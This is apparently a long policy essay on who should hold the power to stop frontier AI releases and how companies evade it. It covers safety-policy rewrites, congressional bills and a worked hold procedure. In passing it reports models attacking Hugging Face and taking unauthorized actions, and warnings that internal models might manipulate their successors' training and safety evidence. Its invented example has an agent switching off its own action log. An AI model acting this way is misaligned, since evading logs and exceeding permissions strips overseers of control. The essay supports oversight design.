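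An evaluator whose only option was to ban a model permanently would face a similar problem. A short pause is a more believable threat. The evaluator could also agree in advance that a certain number of unresolved serious findings would automatically trigger a pause. The company would then dispute how serious each finding was, and some pauses would result from several problems that were each tolerable alone.

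Testing a stop power makes disuse easier to spot. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They want companies to exercise it under independent observation or admit that they have not. A realistic drill would have to delay real work, because a drill on paper would not show whether managers would comply when a stop hurt their interests.

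### A public test before the safety board's approval

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. It included an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such uses beforehand, but it had not approved the test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of The New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had run small tests with the early model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them later. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that an OpenAI director learned of the breach from an employee, not from Altman,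 the company's chief executive.

No serious harm from these tests is publicly known. But members of the public were using a model that the safety board had not cleared, and later approval could not have protected them. If a company can call a deployment a small test rather than a release, it can give the public access to a model without triggering the stop power.

The wording of announcements today leaves room for similar exceptions. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the "general release" of new advanced models. Such a pause does not in itself rule out access for selected customers or the company's own staff.

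A stricter rule would treat any access by people outside the company as a release, however few they are and whatever the company calls it. This would slow useful trials, because companies often find faults by giving a model to a small group first. The rule would also need an exception for outside evaluators, which companies might try to stretch.

### Keeping a stopped model for internal use

A company barred from releasing a model can still use it to write software, run experiments and train the next model. It loses sales but keeps much of the competitive benefit. Over time, a stop on releases might widen the gap between the models a company has and the models the public knows about.

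Internal use can also be more dangerous than outside use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that models used widely inside AI companies may be able to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that some forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

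Anthropic's policy partly covers the internal use of unreleased models. Its risk reports must include an unreleased model if staff are using it and the company decides that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models in certain areas. Models that do large-scale research entirely on their own always count. But Anthropic has up to 30 days after deciding this to publish its analysis, so outsiders may not read about the model until its use is well under way. The August report also has a section on review before internal use, but Anthropic conducts that review itself.

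OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a stronger written commitment. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results.) That would create a checkpoint months before a release. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and has not given an outsider the power to reject one.

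Both companies have voluntarily halted internal work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended some training, paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests of them. In its October policy roadmap, Anthropic accepts that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with limits on the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

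The obvious safeguard is to extend the stop to internal use and large training runs. Evaluators would then have to follow a model continuously instead of arriving shortly before its launch, and a mistaken stop could interrupt safety research as well as other work. Monitoring also takes computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent computing overhead.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

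Companies can also avoid a stop by changing the rule that would trigger it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has no such unconditional commitment.

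One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and better models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also complained that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and said that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing RAND research that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

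The policy gives competition as the main reason for the change. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also given Business Insider "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still commits to delaying "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though it will delay only while it believes the lead is significant. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

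Neither commitment applies if Anthropic and a careless rival are about equally advanced, although the pressure to release may be greatest then. Under the policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause in cases that neither commitment covers.

Critics saw Anthropic's change to a conditional policy as a broken promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the change was "massive" because the old text had read as unconditional. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

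That conclusion seems too strong, because the rewrite also added some outside scrutiny. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. An April revision let the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. But the reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release, so withholding approval would not necessarily delay a particular model.

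Anthropic has also delayed a model even without the old promise in place. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but it does not replace a commitment, because Anthropic chose when to begin the pause and can choose when to end it.

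Smaller edits can matter as much as a rewrite. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July, and two of them changed the definition of the threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold makes an outside review compulsory when the public report has significant redactions. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. The July version specifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress on some tasks had roughly doubled, so the exact definition could determine whether such a review is required.

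### OpenAI's narrower legal document

OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework when it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said the older document was still the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

A company has a sensible reason to keep its more ambitious commitments out of the newer framework, which is its legal document. If it could be fined for breaking them, it might remove them and promise only what the law requires. But keeping them separate leaves the stronger commitments with weaker enforcement, since the penalties under SB 53 apply to the newer framework, as Not For Private Gain points out.

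That document applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework covers internal use more broadly. So if OpenAI kept a dangerous model for its own staff, it might violate its voluntary policy but not the document that California enforces.

OpenAI also changed its voluntary policy in April 2025, dropping an earlier commitment not to release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The revised framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and keeps the overall risk from rising meaningfully. When several companies have such clauses, one careless release can let all of them loosen their requirements. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raised this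 danger in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, after studying twelve companies' policies. They found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification and that most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause.

A company can also weaken the staff who apply the rules without changing the rules themselves. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

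### Making the rules harder to change

Insiders control changes to the policies at both companies. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

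A stop power would be harder to avoid if the company needed the evaluator's consent to weaken the rules behind it. A milder version would require 90 days' public notice of any such change and keep the old rules in force for models already in training, so that executives could not rewrite a threshold in the week a model crossed it.

The drawback is that bad rules would also last longer. Anthropic had reasonable grounds to think that some of its thresholds were poorly defined, and OpenAI's framework went out of date. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without doing so, which left staff to work out the safeguards as they went. A notice period should therefore apply only to changes that loosen the rules, so that a company can tighten them the same day. The evaluator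 should decide which changes loosen them.

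## Who should hold the stop, and what should happen once it is used?

The power to stop a release would probably work best if it were divided. Evaluators who work closely with the model could start a short hold, an outside body could decide whether to make it a binding stop, and a law could prevent the company from withdrawing from the arrangement. Nobody has tried the whole arrangement, but parts of it exist at NASA, in US securities law and in proposals now before Congress.

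### Three possible holders

| | Body inside the company | Outside evaluator with a contract | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Company rules, sometimes backed by promises to a state | An agreement with the company | A statute |
| Knowledge | Best, through daily contact with staff and unfinished models | Good while the company allows access | Depends on its staff and its power to demand information |
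| Independence | Weak, because the company appoints and usually pays the members | Good if the money comes from elsewhere | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians |
| Weakest point | Executives can reorganise it or leave it uninformed | The company can withdraw or break the agreement | Too few qualified staff, and no authority abroad |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee falls between the first and last columns because it is part of the organisation, but its powers come partly from commitments made to two attorneys general. No AI company has publicly given an outside evaluator a contractual right to stop a release.

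A contract that lets an evaluator stop a release could be hard to enforce. Courts usually remedy a broken contract by awarding damages for the other side's loss, but an evaluator loses almost nothing when a company releases a model over the evaluator's objection. The two sides could agree on a large sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that works as a penalty. The evaluator could also ask a judge to halt the release, though the company might release the model before the hearing.

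The contract would therefore need some pressure that doesn't depend on a lawsuit. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business. They cite the New York clearing house as a precedent. Banks settled payments through it before the United States had a central bank. It examined its members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the clearing house for its daily business. AI companies also need cloud providers, but some of the largest providers have invested in the companies they would have to discipline.

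### NASA's technical authority

NASA has the best-known example of a separately funded safety body inside an organisation. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had been left to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. At the time, the safety staff also depended for money on the programme they were supposed to check.

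The board recommended an independent technical authority. It would set the engineering requirements, decide alone whether anyone could depart from them, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA first gave this role to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical staff outside the programmes' chain of command. Under the agency's management rules, a programme manager needs their formal agreement before accepting certain safety risks. If the two sides disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary. But the manager may go ahead "at risk" in the meantime, as long as the next level up knows.

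In June 2006, NASA was preparing the second shuttle flight since the *Columbia* accident. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam could still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would create pressure to rush later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but accepted the decision because the crew had a refuge. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and landed safely.

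The landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed, but he handled the override well because the public knew who had objected, who had overruled them and why. An AI company could disclose the same things without giving anyone a veto, though it might not have a comparable refuge if the release went wrong. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

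Separate funding also has limits. It protects the people who object, and at NASA it gives them power over a programme manager, but the head of the agency can still overrule them. A separately funded body at an AI company could restrain the team that wants to launch a product, but not a determined chief executive.

### Moving the last word outside the company

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose using their pooled fund to pay for an independent team inside each frontier company, with the same access as an employee. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One named person, who would not report to the chief executive, could stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test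 environment.

The independent body would decide whether to extend an emergency stop, and the company could appeal. Overrides would be public, but the supervisors would keep the names of people who had challenged a decision confidential, so a junior employee could object without public attention. The supervisors would have to wait before taking a job at the company.

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds each power, how they make decisions and how long checking takes. They leave the power to stop a release to a later contract, and they expect that lasting oversight will require a law. This makes the first step easy, but a company could take it and never go further.

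The independent body is the least finished part of the plan. In one outline, it would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and only a majority of the others could remove a member. No contributor could provide more than 20 percent of its money, so it would need at least five contributors. If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the other four would each be over the limit until someone else joined. This is one reason to let large investors contribute too.

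The body's design also doesn't match its job. In the outline, it judges whether companies have given adequate public answers about who controls their systems, but it doesn't inspect models or certify that they are safe. Yet it would have to decide whether to extend an emergency stop, which it could hardly do well without technical staff and access to the model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues raise many of the objections to their own plan. A contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The supervisors would depend on the company for access, and many of the people able to do the work would have come from AI companies. A public map of who holds each power would show outsiders whom to pressure. No human supervisor can stop a system that acts faster than people can respond, so the plan assumes that someone else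 has solved the technical problem of shutting it down. Rosenbacke and colleagues also collected fifty older institutions that resemble parts of their design, from quarantine to the football referee, but they present these as illustrations rather than proof that it would work.

They report receiving no funding for the paper. Three of them disclose an interest in tools for reviewing decisions. This bears most directly on the proposal that companies keep detailed records of decisions, which could create customers for such tools. It is less relevant to the pooled fund and the outside stop, which both have other support, including the experiment with Gujarat's auditors.

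### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would give the U.S. government power to block a model. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None was law as of 4 December 2026. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who may block a model | Status in early December |
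|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, if the model is dangerous | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
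| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte announced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a much longer draft published only seven weeks earlier, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Policy Gradients reported that the July version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined her. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding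 federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would require approval before every release of an advanced model (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). Schiff had argued in September for a law putting independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues say the approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

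The SAFE AI Act has the widest reach, because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests models by agreement, limit how fast a company's models improve. The bill's three sponsors, one of them a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger". That power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. A company that released a model every eight weeks could release nine in that time.

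Other lawmakers have had similar ideas. A July House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

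The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Under an approval system such as MONITOR's, the company needs permission to release, so doubt tends to work against release. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of the risks the draft covers, and reports critics' complaint that the draft lets companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

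The word "imminent" would cause trouble here, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought it did in the offshore stop-work rule. In the earlier example of a $200 million delay, a 5 percent chance of disaster would easily justify a stop, but a judge might well refuse to call the disaster imminent, particularly if the harm could take months to appear. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

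A court offers protection against an agency that acts without good reason, but it would make more sense to hold the hearing after a short stop than before it. Federal judges already do something like this with temporary restraining orders, which they can issue without hearing the other side but which normally expire within 14 days.

The length of a block has received less public attention than the power to impose one. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act, for example, gives a ground for emergency orders but no maximum length. Securities law shows why a limit matters. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a share for ten days without a hearing. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same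 facts.

### The case against a government veto

An agency with a veto may lack the staff to use it well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on one proposed framework, a federal gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five companies each release a model every eight weeks and a thorough review takes twelve weeks. The agency would face about 33 models a year and would need eight review teams working continuously. With only four teams, it would have to approve some models without a thorough review or let a backlog build up that legislators had not voted for.

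Officials may also stop too many releases, because the public blames them more readily for disasters than for products that never appear. The economist Sam Peltzman made a version of this argument about medicines in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that a new drug worked before it could be sold. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year then fell by more than half, and Peltzman calculated that patients lost more from missing or late drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries saw one too, so the size of the law's effect is uncertain.

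A government could also use a veto for purposes other than safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations, and sometimes for investment and taxes. An administration could hold up a model to punish a company for its politics, or clear a dangerous one because the armed forces wanted it. A written standard and a right to go to court would make this harder, though a company that sells to the government might hesitate to sue.

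American free speech law is another obstacle, at least for models whose weights anyone can download. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech and that requiring a licence to export it was unconstitutional. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled. Model weights are much less like writing than source code is, so it is unclear how a court would treat them.

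These are good arguments against making every release wait for a government signature. They are weaker against a short emergency power that a court reviews within days, because such a power needs fewer staff and does less damage when officials are wrong. Leaving the work to private evaluators doesn't solve the capacity problem, since they recruit from the same small group of experts. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier companies, having the government do the testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

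With private testing, it also matters who hires the tester. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

### One release, from alert to restart

The procedure below combines these ideas. The company, the model and all the numbers are invented.

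| Step | Who decides | Deadline | If no one acts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | The safety lead on duty, after any tester's call | 4 hours | A hold begins | Andon |
| 2. 48-hour hold | The testers, who must file written evidence to continue | 48 hours | The hold ends | Andon, though far longer |
| 3. Expert review | Three outside experts on call | 7 days | The hold continues and the evidence goes forward as it stands | Data monitoring committee |
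| 4. Written reply | The chief executive | 2 days | Silence counts as accepting the experts' advice | Dissent Channel, with the default reversed |
| 5. Binding stop | A named supervisor outside the company | 1 day | The experts' advice takes effect; if they gave none, the hold ends | No precedent in the three |
| 6. Appeal | A separate outside panel | 2 days to file, 7 to decide | The stop runs to its 30-day limit | No precedent in the three |
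| 7. Conditional restart | The supervisor, after a new test | 7 days from the company's evidence | The stop runs to its 30-day limit | Partly andon; the outside check is new |

A company plans to release a model on Friday. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, a tester finds that when the model works as an agent, it sometimes switches off the log of its actions. It did so in 6 of 40 runs, while the model it will replace did so in 1 of 200. If the two models were equally likely to do this and the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times.

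The tester alerts the safety lead, who could clear the alert with a written reason. But the lead is in a launch meeting and does not respond by 2 p.m., so the hold begins automatically. The testers have until Thursday afternoon to rule out a fault in the test itself. They find none and file their evidence. If they had filed nothing, the hold would have ended and Friday's launch could have gone ahead.

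The experts see the full results, including any the company considers confidential. A week later, they report that the problem appears only when the model acts as an agent. They advise the company to release the chat version and hold back the agent. The FDA can make a similar distinction with a partial hold. The chief executive replies in writing that a separate monitoring program would catch an agent that had switched off its log, but includes no test of that program.

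The chat version goes on sale, but the supervisor finds the reply inadequate and stops the agent for up to 30 days. From this point nobody at the company can lift the stop. None of the three older arrangements has a step like this, and the nearest precedent is the FDA's clinical hold.

The company appeals, arguing that 40 runs are too few. The appeal panel upholds the stop because even a cautious estimate of the failure rate is about 7 percent. But it agrees that the company needs a clear target, and allows a restart if a repaired model completes 600 new runs without switching off the log. A clean result would show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.5 percent.

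That target is demanding, because a model that switched off its log once in 1,000 runs would fail the test 45 percent of the time. The panel could allow one failure and require more runs, which would reject fewer good models but take longer. In this case the repaired model passes, and the supervisor lets the company offer the agent to a limited group of customers first.

The process takes at most three weeks through the end of the appeal. If each day of delay costs $3 million and the release could cause $10 billion in harm, a 48-hour hold costs $6 million and is worth it when the chance of preventing that harm is above 0.06 percent. A three-week stop costs $63 million, so the chance must be above 0.63 percent. This is why one tester's suspicion is enough to start the hold, while a longer stop requires experts, a reply and an outside decision.

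Some extra rules would protect the procedure from abuse. Testers could not start a second hold on the same evidence, which is roughly the principle of *SEC v. Sloan*. The clock would pause whenever the company owed the experts information, so the company could not benefit from answering slowly. Only the outside body could extend a stop beyond 30 days, and it would have to publish its reasons. If the body lifted a stop against the supervisor's advice, perhaps because hospitals urgently needed the model to repair a security flaw, it would publish the name of the person responsible, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend.

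### Why the default may matter more than the veto

Suppose two companies give the same evaluator the same veto. The evaluator recognises 80 percent of dangerous models but can finish only 60 percent of its reviews before the deadline.

At the first company, a model is released if the evaluator has not decided by the deadline. The evaluator stops 48 percent of the dangerous models (0.6 × 0.8), so 52 percent reach the public. At the second company, a model waits until the evaluator clears it. The only dangerous models released by the deadline are those the evaluator reviewed in time and misjudged, which is 12 percent (0.6 × 0.2). The first company therefore releases more than four times as many dangerous models by the deadline, even though both evaluators have the same formal power and the same number of staff.

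The disadvantage for the second company is that 40 percent of its safe models miss their launch dates too. But these delays give it a reason to speed up the review by handing over records promptly or paying into a fund for more reviewers, whereas the first company benefits when the review runs late. NASA's rule resembles the first company's, since a manager may proceed at risk while the dispute continues. On a programme that takes years, the two sides may still settle the matter before launch, but an AI release could be over in an afternoon.

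A deadline can make a review worse, even when the default favours waiting. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely than other drugs to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the data and the team revised its figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The FDA did not have to approve a drug when time ran out, but the pressure to meet the deadline may have been enough to weaken its reviews.

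The default outcome when someone fails to act can differ from step to step. In the procedure above, it usually goes against whichever side could have ended the delay. The company loses if its safety lead or chief executive stays silent, and the testers lose if they file no evidence. If an outside body misses its deadline, the stop can remain in place only up to the 30-day limit, because the company can't make that body work faster.

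That last choice is debatable. It protects companies from a slow or underfunded supervisor, but it would also let a dangerous model out if the supervisor failed to act. That risk may be acceptable for a fault like the one in the example, since the company could withdraw the agent if customers reported trouble. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or if the company plans to publish its weights, the stop should continue until the outside body lifts it.
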